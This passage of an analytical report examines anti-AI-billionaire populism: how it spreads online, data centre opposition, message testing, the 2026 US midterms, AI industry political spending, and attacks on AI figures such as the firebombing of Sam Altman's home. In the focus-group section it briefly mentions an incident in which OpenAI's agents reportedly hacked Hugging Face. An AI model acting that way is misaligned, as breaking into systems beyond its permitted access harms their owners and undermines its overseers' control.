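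They also tried to separate two reasons why people join in. Some hear the news directly, and others see accounts they follow talking about it. Their test case was DeepSeek R1, a cheap and powerful Chinese model that caused a panic on the stock market in January 2025. They compared 588 members of anti-AI activist groups with 349 members of pro-AI ones, and borrowed a formula from the study of epidemics:

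reproduction number = (rate of spread per follower link ÷ rate at which people stop posting) × connectedness of the network

If this number is above 1, the discussion can grow as followers pick it up from each other, but if it is below 1, the discussion dies out unless more news keeps it going.

Both groups reacted to the news itself at about 110 times their usual rate. But the reproduction number at the peak was 1.81 among the pro-AI activists and 1.08 among the anti-AI activists, whose discussion peaked earlier and faded faster. The pro-AI network was about 1.3 times as connected, and discussion spread about 1.3 times as readily along its links. Multiplied together, these two differences account for the gap between the reproduction numbers.

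Opponents of AI may therefore depend more on a steady supply of news to keep discussing a topic. But one event is weak evidence. A capable new model is more exciting to people who like AI, and a scandal about an American chief executive might have produced the opposite result.

### Local data centre groups

Local opponents of data centres seem to learn from one another. The Soufan Center describes a "contagion effect" in which residents near working data centres post about noise, water pollution, higher bills and the lack of jobs, and people elsewhere then try to stop construction before it starts. Hundreds of local groups were active in 42 American states by the end of 2025, according to the research firm Data Center Watch.

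The spread of groups opposing data centres doesn't prove that they copied each other. Copying is plausible, because residents of a town that has never had a data centre have few ways to find out what living beside one is like except from people elsewhere. But companies were proposing data centres in many places at once, and residents could have objected independently for the same reasons. Koyama and colleagues found that the gap between opposing and favourable posts widened over 86 weeks, which fits either explanation. A better test would be whether, among towns facing similar proposals, opposition formed sooner where residents had contact with groups elsewhere.

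It is also unclear how much of the anti-elite framing spreads along with the practical advice. A group that passes on tips about water permits may never mention Altman or Musk. Who people blame can also vary by place. In the Spanish region of Aragon, where Amazon and Microsoft have been building data centres, the Soufan Center found that people were angry mainly at their own elected officials and less at the foreign companies.

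## What message tests and the 2026 US elections show

Many candidates who campaigned against AI billionaires or data centres won in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Many other Democrats also won, in a year when President Trump was unpopular and prices were high. Voters approved nearly every local measure against data centres. The results show that a candidate could oppose the AI industry and win, but not that hostility to AI leaders decided any race.

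### A shared villain and different remedies

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon agree on very little, but both say that a few very rich men are forcing AI on ordinary Americans. Politicians on the left and right who make this complaint want different things done about it.

Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist who won Michigan's Senate seat, is a clear example of the left-wing version. He promised to crack down on monopolies, tax billionaires and regulate AI, according to Financial Express. He also held a rally in front of a huge data centre site in Saline Township, two months after OpenAI and Oracle broke ground there. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reported him saying that the country could not approve any more data centres "until we have federal-level guardrails". Sanders, who wants a halt to new data centres, campaigned for him and called the race a test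 of whether billionaire-funded super PACs would keep dominating elections.

On the right, James Fishback ran in the Republican primary for governor of Florida. Financial Express describes him as an extreme-right candidate who attracted many young men with racial provocations and a call to ban data centres outright. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree it is safe.

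El-Sayed's pause would end once the law protected communities, and his taxes would take some of the billionaires' money. Fishback's ban has no such end point. Bannon's ban would stop one kind of research but leave the owners of AI companies free to profit from everything else. These politicians could vote together for a pause on construction, but they would probably disagree about what should follow it. Mudde's description of populism as "thin" fits this pattern, since El-Sayed's campaign combines the same villain with redistribution and Fishback's with racial politics.

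Some of the winning rhetoric was strictly populist, or close to it. James Talarico, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in Texas, described the country's basic struggle as "top versus bottom", which divides people by wealth. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship there, calls her politics "economic populism". In a speech quoted by Common Dreams (2026), she contrasted families who pay their taxes and do everything right with "the wealthy and well-connected who play by different rules". That contrast is moral, as Mudde's definition requires, but she did not say that her opponent's voters were not real Texans, so she would not meet Müller's test. She was also criticizing the wealthy in general, not only AI billionaires.

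### Does blaming billionaires work better than other messages?

A good test would show some people a message that blames AI billionaires and show others an equally long message about safety, jobs or children. A control group would see nothing about AI. Researchers would assign people to the groups at random, so that any difference in how they then planned to vote came from the messages. None of the available tests does all of this.

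Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, reports the largest set of experiments in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). Between January 2025 and March 2026, the firm tested more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts and estimated how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism did better than videos on other political topics. The text doesn't give the size of the difference or compare these videos with ones that talk about AI in other ways.

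The firm's example of such an advertisement also combines several messages. It warns that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years and accuses "mega-corporations" of wanting to keep all the profits. It promises a guaranteed job, income protection of up to $250,000, health care without premiums and security against losing one's home, with corporations and billionaires paying for it all. If the advertisement wins people over, it could be because they resent billionaires or because they want the income protection.

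*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, objects that the 75 per cent figure has no credible basis. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". That is a serious criticism of the advertisement, but an experiment can still measure whether a false claim persuades people. The result doesn't show how well an accurate advertisement would work.

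ITIF's complaint about leading questions is partly right. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers, even if that limits companies' profits, and helping companies, even if they eliminate jobs. Fifty-eight per cent chose the workers and 20 per cent chose the companies, as one would expect from that wording. ITIF also says that Blue Rose primed people with talk of elites using new technology against them and then treated their agreement as confirmation, but the question it seems to mean did not mention technology. In response to that question, 64 per cent agreed that America is "rigged for the elite", and 26 per cent thought it mostly fair. The question is closer to a test of populism than any that pollsters have asked about AI leaders, and most Americans seem to hold this belief about the economy as a whole.

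Tests on other subjects give some idea of how much effect a campaign could have. Swayable, a company that sells this kind of testing, reports that the average political advertisement raises support for Democrats by about 1 percentage point, and the best ones by more than 5. Center for American Progress (2026) tested a message about holding down grocery prices that moved House vote choice by 2.1 points, placing it in the 91st percentile. That message called food prices an emergency and promised families hundreds of dollars a year, but it didn't blame any billionaire, so a message can evidently do well without doing so.

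### Which AI messages people prefer

Tests that compare one AI message with another mostly measure preference. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, the AI safety group. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each message therefore appeared about

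1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 = 3,543 times.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, and existential risk came last. A message's theme mattered more than its wording.

Inequality is the theme closest to the anti-elite framing, so its low score is weak evidence against the idea that blaming the rich is the best way to interest people in AI. The evidence is weak because a message can criticize inequality without blaming anyone, and a message about jobs can blame a billionaire by name. Adults aged 25 to 34 responded more strongly to inequality than other age groups did.

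The method also gives only relative scores, so one of the 18 messages would come first even if all of them were useless. The jobs theme did well, but it may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

AI leaders' own warnings seem to persuade liberals much more than conservatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants registered their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first script, in July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

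In August the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no number. The researchers also cut a weak argument that AI makes people dumber and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not have caused the whole effect.

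The July result suggests that Sanders's clips of AI executives may persuade fewer conservatives than one might expect. However, Sanders uses executives mainly to warn about jobs, while Engagious used them to warn about catastrophe. Engagious does not say who paid for the research, and a few focus groups cannot represent the country.

### Why a popular message may not win votes

People can like a message because they already agree with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign shows two advertisements to separate groups of 1,000 voters. In the first group, 700 people like the advertisement, but nearly all of them were going to vote Democratic anyway, and only five change their vote. In the second group, only 450 like it, but 20 change their vote. A candidate should pick the second advertisement, even though a preference test would rank the first one higher.

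Hewitt and Broockman (2024) warn that focus groups and intuition may not reliably show which advertisements persuade people. Randomised experiments are better, but survey participants watch videos they might have skipped at home. Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* argues that a message nobody hears cannot persuade anyone. In a real campaign, opponents also reply, and an effect measured a minute after the video may be gone by election day.

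Good tests are scarce partly because the effects are so small. To detect a difference of 1 point between two messages when voters are evenly divided, with the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs roughly

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.01² = 39,200 people per message.

Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer, and 0.01 is the 1-point difference. The two numbers in brackets set a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote can considerably reduce the number of people needed, but a few focus groups would still be too small.

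### The two AI networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied the strategy of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. It planned to build a large fund, punish candidates who wanted rules it opposed, and support friendly ones in both parties. A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later. The table uses figures from HR NEWS, most of which come from The Intercept's analysis of federal records.

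| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One national framework, which critics say would block state AI laws | Transparency rules, chip export controls and no block on state laws |
| Donors | Greg Brockman and his wife, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic gave to a related nonprofit |
| Bores primary | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |
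| General-election spending by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. But funding the nonprofit's other work can still free up more of its remaining money for campaigns.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They then largely withdrew, although Leading the Future still had $34 million. Only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Matt Sledge of The Intercept attributes the retreat to public hostility towards data centres and AI. This is plausible, but a group that wants allies in both parties also has good reason to avoid close races between them.

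### How much Musk and other donors gave

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put Musk's spending on Republicans in Texas at about $224 million. IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face* (2026) cites an Associated Press figure of at least $445 million for his spending on Republican candidates, including $158 million in support of Ken Paxton, who lost the Texas Senate race to Talarico. If the larger figure includes the smaller one, about half of Musk's money went to Texas and about $221 million went elsewhere. The remainder is approximate because the two news organisations may have stopped counting on different dates.

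Other donors' totals differ for a similar reason. The Intercept reports $25 million from the Brockmans in an account of Leading the Future, while Miller and colleagues report $50 million from them over the whole election cycle. Miller and colleagues also count $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly to Republicans.

The AI networks' spending was small compared with these sums. Musk alone spent nearly nine times as much as both networks spent in the primaries. Much of the billionaires' money was ordinary support for the Republican Party, so describing all of it as spending on AI would be misleading.

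### Who won and who lost

By 6 November Democrats had won at least 54 Senate seats, including seven that Republicans had held, and at least 253 House seats, with 21 House races still undecided, according to Mesa (2026), in *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*. Several winners had made data centres or technology companies part of their campaigns:

- Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott, whom Musk supported, and promised a moratorium on new data centres.
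- Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted of Ohio after attacking his votes for tax breaks for data centre developers.
- Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham.
- Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his support for state AI laws central to his campaign.

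Alex Bores is the best-known case on the other side. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future chose him as its first target. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had 39.1 per cent to his 35 with most of the votes counted.

The industry's victory in that race is hard to interpret. The AI network that supported Bores outspent the one that opposed him, but a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, so Lasher's side had more money in total. The governor, Bloomberg and the retiring congressman also endorsed Lasher. Bores got plenty of publicity as an enemy of the AI industry and still lost, so the anti-elite framing was not enough to win a primary among Manhattan Democrats, though it may have helped him come close.

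Several candidates backed by AI money won, so such backing does not ensure defeat. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina held off a progressive challenger in March with more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida in the primaries, and he won in November. It also supported Chris Gober, a lawyer for Musk, who won a Republican primary in Texas. These wins are weak evidence that the money helped, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats in the general election.

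Attacking billionaires did not guarantee victory either. Angie Nixon, a democratic socialist who wanted to tax billionaires' wealth, narrowly lost to Senator Ashley Moody in Florida. Abbott and Paxton, both Republicans, turned against data centres, and Abbott stopped issuing permits, but both lost.

### The data centre ballot measures

Voters in about 40 places restricted or banned data centres. The published counts differ slightly:

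- Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) says that 40 of 41 measures passed.
- Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says that opponents of data centres won all but two of 41, or 39.
- Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, cites a tracker with close to 40 approved measures, mostly in Ohio and Illinois.
- IBTimes UK cites a Washington Post count of at least 38 jurisdictions.

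The Post counted places rather than measures, and gave its figure as a minimum. Reason and Talking Points Memo report the same total but differ on one result, possibly because of a late count or a different definition of a win. By either count, voters approved at least 95 per cent of the measures.

These were mostly local votes. Reason describes all 41 as local initiatives, although Talking Points Memo's references to a ban "in Ohio" and a moratorium "in Maine" could be read as meaning state laws. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that most Americans' ballots had no such measure. Local campaigns presumably got measures onto the ballot where people were already angry, so the results probably overstate opposition to data centers in a typical town.

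The measures were about data centres, so someone could vote for a ban because of noise or water use and have no complaint against Altman. Talking Points Memo describes an August survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views of data centres in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Thirteen per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and the example given was from someone who wanted AI "proven safe" and didn't mention billionaires.

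### What the exit polls asked

In the NBC News exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said data centres were important to their choice for Congress, with 23 per cent calling them "crucial" and 33 per cent a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Seventy-six per cent opposed a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The networks have shared exit poll data in past elections, so this may not be separate confirmation.

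In an NBC poll in October, only 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. This does not contradict the previous result, because a voter can call the economy, health care and data centres all "crucial" but can name only one as the most important. The 3 per cent figure is a better measure of the salience of data centres, the weight people give them compared with other issues. Blue Rose similarly found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other in a year.

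None of these questions mentioned AI leaders or billionaires. When people say data centres were crucial to their vote, it isn't clear whether they were thinking of their electricity bill, their well water or Elon Musk.

### Did hostility to AI billionaires decide races?

Some Democrats and campaigners think it did. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, credited "econ populism" and said that the alliance between Big Tech and Republicans had created the conditions for it. Representative Greg Casar called the result an early sign of an AI "earthquake" in politics. Even if these beliefs are wrong, they can change what Congress does, because politicians act on what they think they learned from an election.

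The president's unpopularity is a simpler explanation for the national result. Mesa reports that in the AP Voter Poll of about 79,500 people, 44 per cent said they meant their House vote to express opposition to Trump. About two-thirds said his policies had made the economy worse, and roughly a third called the war with Iran crucial to their vote. CBS News (2026) described the election as "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and found that most voters called inflation a hardship. Democrats also gained among men, Latinos and white women, and a swing that broad is hard to attribute to one industry.

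Electricity bills link the general anger about prices to data centres. Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission in November 2025, after Georgia Power raised bills six times in two years. But Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025) lists several reasons for rising bills besides data centres, such as modernising the grid and protecting it from storms and wildfires. Voters angry about their bills may blame the governor, the utility or the president as readily as an AI company.

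Talking Points Memo's survey has the best evidence that opposition to data centres itself increased support for Democrats. Among opponents of local data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican. Opposition was still correlated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the effect could run the other way. Trump praised data centres loudly before the election, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centres too.

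Other evidence suggests that the issue moved few votes. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre near them, but that Republicans still voted mainly for their party's candidates. Reason cites an analysis of advertising in which Democrats who emphasised data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Democrats could no longer stand out because so many Republicans had also turned against data centres. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more likely to campaign on the issue, in which case the advertisements may have helped them, but not enough to close the gap.

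An issue that moves few votes can still decide a very close race. If one voter in 100 switches from a Republican to a Democrat, the margin changes by 2 points, which changes the winner only if the Republican would otherwise have won by less than 2 points. El-Sayed won his Democratic primary by about 1 point, so his attacks on billionaires could have decided the result, but his stance on health care or Israel, or almost anything else that distinguished him from his opponent, could have too.

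The explanations make different predictions about where Democrats should have gained most.

| Explanation | Where the swing to Democrats should be largest |
|---|---|
| Trump's unpopularity | Wherever his approval fell furthest, whatever the candidates said about AI |
| Prices | Where living costs rose most, with or without data centres |
| Local electricity and water | Near data centres, or where they raised bills |
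| Hostility to AI billionaires | Where Democrats attacked AI billionaires or Republicans took their money, even far from any data centre |

A researcher could start by matching districts with similar voting histories, price rises, electricity bills and distance from data centres, and then compare

swing where the Democrat attacked AI billionaires − swing where the Democrat did not.

If the swings were 9 points and 8 points, the attacks might have added 1 point to the swing. This would still be uncertain, because candidates choose their own messages, and those who attack billionaires may also be more energetic or more left-wing.

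A campaign could remove that problem by choosing at random which neighbourhoods receive which leaflet. Two leaflets would describe higher electricity bills and propose the same remedy, but only one would blame AI billionaires. Some neighbourhoods would get neither. If the leaflet blaming billionaires won more votes than the other, the anti-elite framing would have persuaded people beyond the effect of the bills alone. If both did equally well, voters were probably responding to the bills.

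## Violence against AI figures and how people online responded

In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre. Four days later, according to prosecutors, a young man attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with a firebomb. Neither attack injured anyone. Many people online cheered the attack on Altman, but in surveys a large majority of Americans reject political violence. Threats are a small share of online posts against data centres.

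### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property early on 10 April. It set fire to a gate, and security staff put out the flames. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI's sworn account of the case, Moreno-Gama then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. He was carrying a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

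He faces both state and federal charges. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, and the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that he meant to kill Altman and anyone else in the house. They carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The firearm charge refers to the firebomb, since federal law classifies incendiary devices as firearms.

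Federal prosecutors have not brought terrorism charges against the Texas man charged over an attack on an AI company. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and acted during a mental health crisis. His parents said he had recently become unwell and had never harmed anyone.

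The court heard on 8 July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis, and that the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that point no court had decided what he did or intended, and the law presumes him innocent.

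Police have also considered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Two days after the attack, police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, after someone fired a gun near Altman's home. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house*, wrote on 14 April that it was unclear whether the shooting was targeted. Some accounts describe it as a second attack on Altman, but without better evidence it should not count as an attack on an AI leader.

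### The shooting in Indianapolis

Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis City-County Council, woke to gunfire at his home at about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April. A note on the doorstep read "No data centers". His eight-year-old son was also at home, and Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that bullets went through the front door and landed a few steps from the table where the boy plays. Most reports say 13 shots were fired, but Gibson said there were 15 or more in WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*.

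Five days earlier, a city commission had approved the rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported in his district. The site is in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood that has suffered industrial pollution, including from a lead facility. Residents had protested for months because they feared more environmental damage. Gibson said the land had been empty for years and the project would help the area.

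The police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted", and the FBI joined the investigation. By late April there had been no arrests, according to The New Republic. The note is therefore almost the only public evidence of a motive, and it doesn't mention AI, billionaires or extinction.

Some of Gibson's critics used anti-elite language. Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026) reports that residents had called him a "traitor" on his social media page and accused him of lobbying for a "billionaire vanity project". Nobody has connected those comments with the gunman, but they show how anger at distant billionaires can be directed at a local official, who is much easier to reach.

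### Approval online and the Mangione comparison

Roytburg read the comments under Instagram and TikTok posts about the attack on Altman and found that nearly all sided against him. One person wrote, "He's not scared enough," and another called the attack good news. Older commentators mostly expressed sympathy for Altman. Roytburg's headline calls this a generational divide, but she was comparing casual comments with those of professional pundits. An anonymous commenter of any age can praise a firebombing at much less risk than a columnist, who could lose a job over it.

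People also compared such attacks with the December 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione with the murder, and some people treated him as a hero. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found people using "luigi-ed" to mean "killed" in posts about data centres, mostly in ways that did not look like credible threats.

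In both cases, the target ran a company that many Americans resent. But many people have already had an insurance claim denied, while extinction from AI is a future event that some people fear. A commenter who cheers both attacks may dislike rich executives and have no view on whether AI could kill everyone.

After Thompson was killed in December 2024, the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), an American group that studies how extreme ideas spread online, examined the ten posts about the shooting that drew the most engagement on X. Six of them supported the killing, openly or by implication, or denigrated the victim. This count is better evidence than a reporter's impression because anyone can repeat it. But the most popular posts show what X's users were likely to see, which can be very different from what most of them thought.

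Comments are a poor guide to public opinion because hardly anyone who sees a post replies to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people see a video about the attack and only 2 per cent of them approve. One in 20 of those who approve leaves a comment, and one in 2,000 of everyone else does. The numbers of comments are then

20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 approving, and 980,000 × 0.0005 = 490 others.

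Two-thirds of the comments approve of an attack, although 98 per cent of viewers do not approve of it. If the platform also puts the most-liked comments at the top, a casual reader may see only approval. Some commenters will be joking, and some will live outside the United States.

Such comments could still do harm if someone already considering violence takes them as encouragement. In PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), 67 per cent of Americans said that political leaders' failure to condemn violent rhetoric contributes a lot to violence. The survey measured opinion, so it doesn't show that they are right.

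### What polls find about support for violence

Pollsters have asked about political violence much more than about attacks on AI leaders. *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.*, by Maese and Ritter, reports a Gallup survey in which five in six Americans said it is never OK to use violence for a political goal and 16 per cent said it sometimes is. Adults under 30 were the most likely to say it is sometimes OK, and age predicted answers better than anything else. Roytburg may therefore be partly right about a generational divide, though online comments can't prove it.

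*Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025*, by researchers at the University of California, Davis, reports a higher figure. In its survey of 8,248 people, 35.6 per cent said violence was usually or always justified to advance at least one of 20 political objectives, up from 32.3 per cent in 2024.

Much of the difference from Gallup probably comes from the number of questions. Suppose that 2 per cent of people endorse violence for each objective, and that it is a different, random 2 per cent each time, perhaps because they misread the question. The share who endorse it at least once is then

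1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33 per cent.

People who accept violence for one purpose are more likely to accept it for another, so real answers are not random. Still, the calculation shows how a large total can come from very little support for each objective. The survey also found no change in the share of people highly willing to commit violence themselves, and that share is a better guide to danger than approval in the abstract.

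The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* lists a more recent preprint, which found that support for political violence had decreased by mid-2026, after the April attacks. The enthusiasm on Instagram was evidently not part of a general rise in support for violence. Support for attacking technology executives may have risen while support for other violence fell, but pollsters would have to ask about executives to find out.

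NCRI later moved from counting posts to surveying people. Fox News reported that it asked more than 1,000 Americans about violence against two prominent political figures, one of them Donald Trump, on a scale from zero to six. The level of support such a survey finds depends on the cutoff for counting an answer as support. If every answer above zero counts, someone who chooses one is grouped with someone who chooses six. Support was higher among women than men, yet the suspects in the attacks Fox News describes were all men, so attitudes are a poor guide to who will act.

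### How common are threats?

From July 2025 to July 2026, the Soufan Center monitored what people said about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit. It collected some posts with an automated keyword search and others by hand. It found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence, and concluded that these were a small fraction of all opposition to data centres.

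The center does not give the total number of opposing posts, so nobody can calculate what fraction were threats, but "small" is very likely correct. Koyama and colleagues' Reddit study included more than 100,000 comments on posts about data centres. Even 900 threats among 100,000 comments would be 0.9 per cent, and the center covered X as well. Rude posts of the kind researchers counted in Reddit's AI communities are far more common than threats.

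Most of the direct threats were against buildings and equipment. A few were against council members, planning commissions or the companies doing the construction. Many of the vaguer threats named no specific target, such as a call to burn down "a data center". The count could be too low because some people use emojis and deliberate misspellings to hide threats from moderators, or too high because others post a picture of a guillotine without meaning it as a threat.

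Posts opposing data centres surged in April 2026 and remained more common afterwards, but threats came only in short bursts. The largest surges in ordinary opposition followed news stories, such as claims that construction of a Meta data centre had polluted drinking water in Georgia. The center thinks stories like this have the greatest potential to radicalise people, because undrinkable water or the loss of a home is more upsetting than a debate about the power grid. That is plausible, but its data measure attention, not whether people who post angrily later commit violence.

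Rare threats can still have serious effects. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May 2026, citing death threats over the data centre there. In July, Extinction Rebellion activists in the Netherlands damaged or tried to damage a Microsoft data centre. They targeted a building rather than a person, but they used the anti-elite framing, complaining of the undemocratic power of a small group of the very wealthiest people.

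The center also lists a plot to attack a UFC fight at the White House in June, which the FBI said it had disrupted. It says one of the plotters' motives was concern about data centers' water use. The link looks weaker in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026), which says one of the criminal affidavits alleges that a suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group that had this concern among others. It is therefore uncertain whether the plot should count as anti-AI violence.

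### Anti-technology extremism

The researcher Jordyn Abrams also wrote *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, published in November 2026 by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET). She separates extremists whose only aim is to destroy a technology or industrial society from those who add hostility to technology to another cause. The best-known example of the first type is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who argued that the industrial system was beyond human control. Abrams draws on the scholar Mauro Lubrano for the second type. He found anti-technology ideas among anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists.

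Some older cases resemble today's hostility to AI leaders. Members of Vulkangruppe, a far-left German group, sabotaged a Tesla factory because they opposed Elon Musk, whom they called a "techno-fascist".

Abrams argues from selected examples that anti-technology content on social media may lead people to violence. Such examples can show that this happens, but not how often. She also quotes a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This evidence is more systematic, but it concerns support for violence rather than violent acts, and the fear may not cause the support, since someone who feels threatened by the world in general might report both.

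In June Abrams made a bolder claim, that AI now drives an extremism of its own and is no longer just an addition to other ideologies. She uses a framework by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, who identifies three kinds of grievance that AI can produce:

- Economic grievances come from changes such as the loss of jobs.
- Institutional grievances concern changes in the power of the state and other institutions, for example when officials use AI to judge people.
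- Social and personal grievances arise when AI damages people's relationships or sense of themselves. A possible example is a case Roytburg mentions, in which a man used an OpenAI product to make a psychological profile of his former girlfriend and sent it to her friends and family.

The framework also includes an "accountability gap", meaning that it is hard to say who is responsible for the harm. If a worker loses a job after a company adopts AI, the blame could lie with the manager, the software company, the developer of the model or the investors, and a complaint to any of them may achieve nothing. The anti-elite framing appeals to people partly because it gives them a specific person to blame. Nearly everyone who acts on that blame would vote against, sue or boycott that person, but someone violent can use it to choose a victim.

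The framework is useful for sorting complaints, but it doesn't fit the Altman case well. Moreno-Gama wrote about extinction, a harm he feared rather than one he had suffered, and this fear doesn't clearly belong to any of the three groups. A list of grievances also can't be used to predict who will turn violent, because millions of people share them.

### What the suspect's writings suggest about causes

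Soon after the attack, people blamed many of those who had spoken about AI. Roytburg lists critical journalists, Altman himself and Stop AI, a protest group that wants to halt the technology. The main proposed causes are warnings about extinction, economic anger, executives' own rhetoric and a wider rise in political violence.

Moreno-Gama's document is the best public evidence for comparing them. According to Villalobos, it has three parts. In the first, Moreno-Gama wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was going to advocate that others kill. The second is about "our impending extinction". In the third, a letter to Altman in case he survived, Moreno-Gama told him to take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself.

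Villalobos quotes only a few passages of the document and says she included only what she needed to justify an arrest, so the rest could change this interpretation. If the defence is right about his psychosis, his stated reasons may explain whom he targeted better than why he became violent.

Part of the content clearly came from extinction warnings. According to The New Republic, he also called himself a "butlerian jihadist" on Instagram, a reference to the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Fortune, 2026). Garry Tan went further and blamed the safety movement and its donors.

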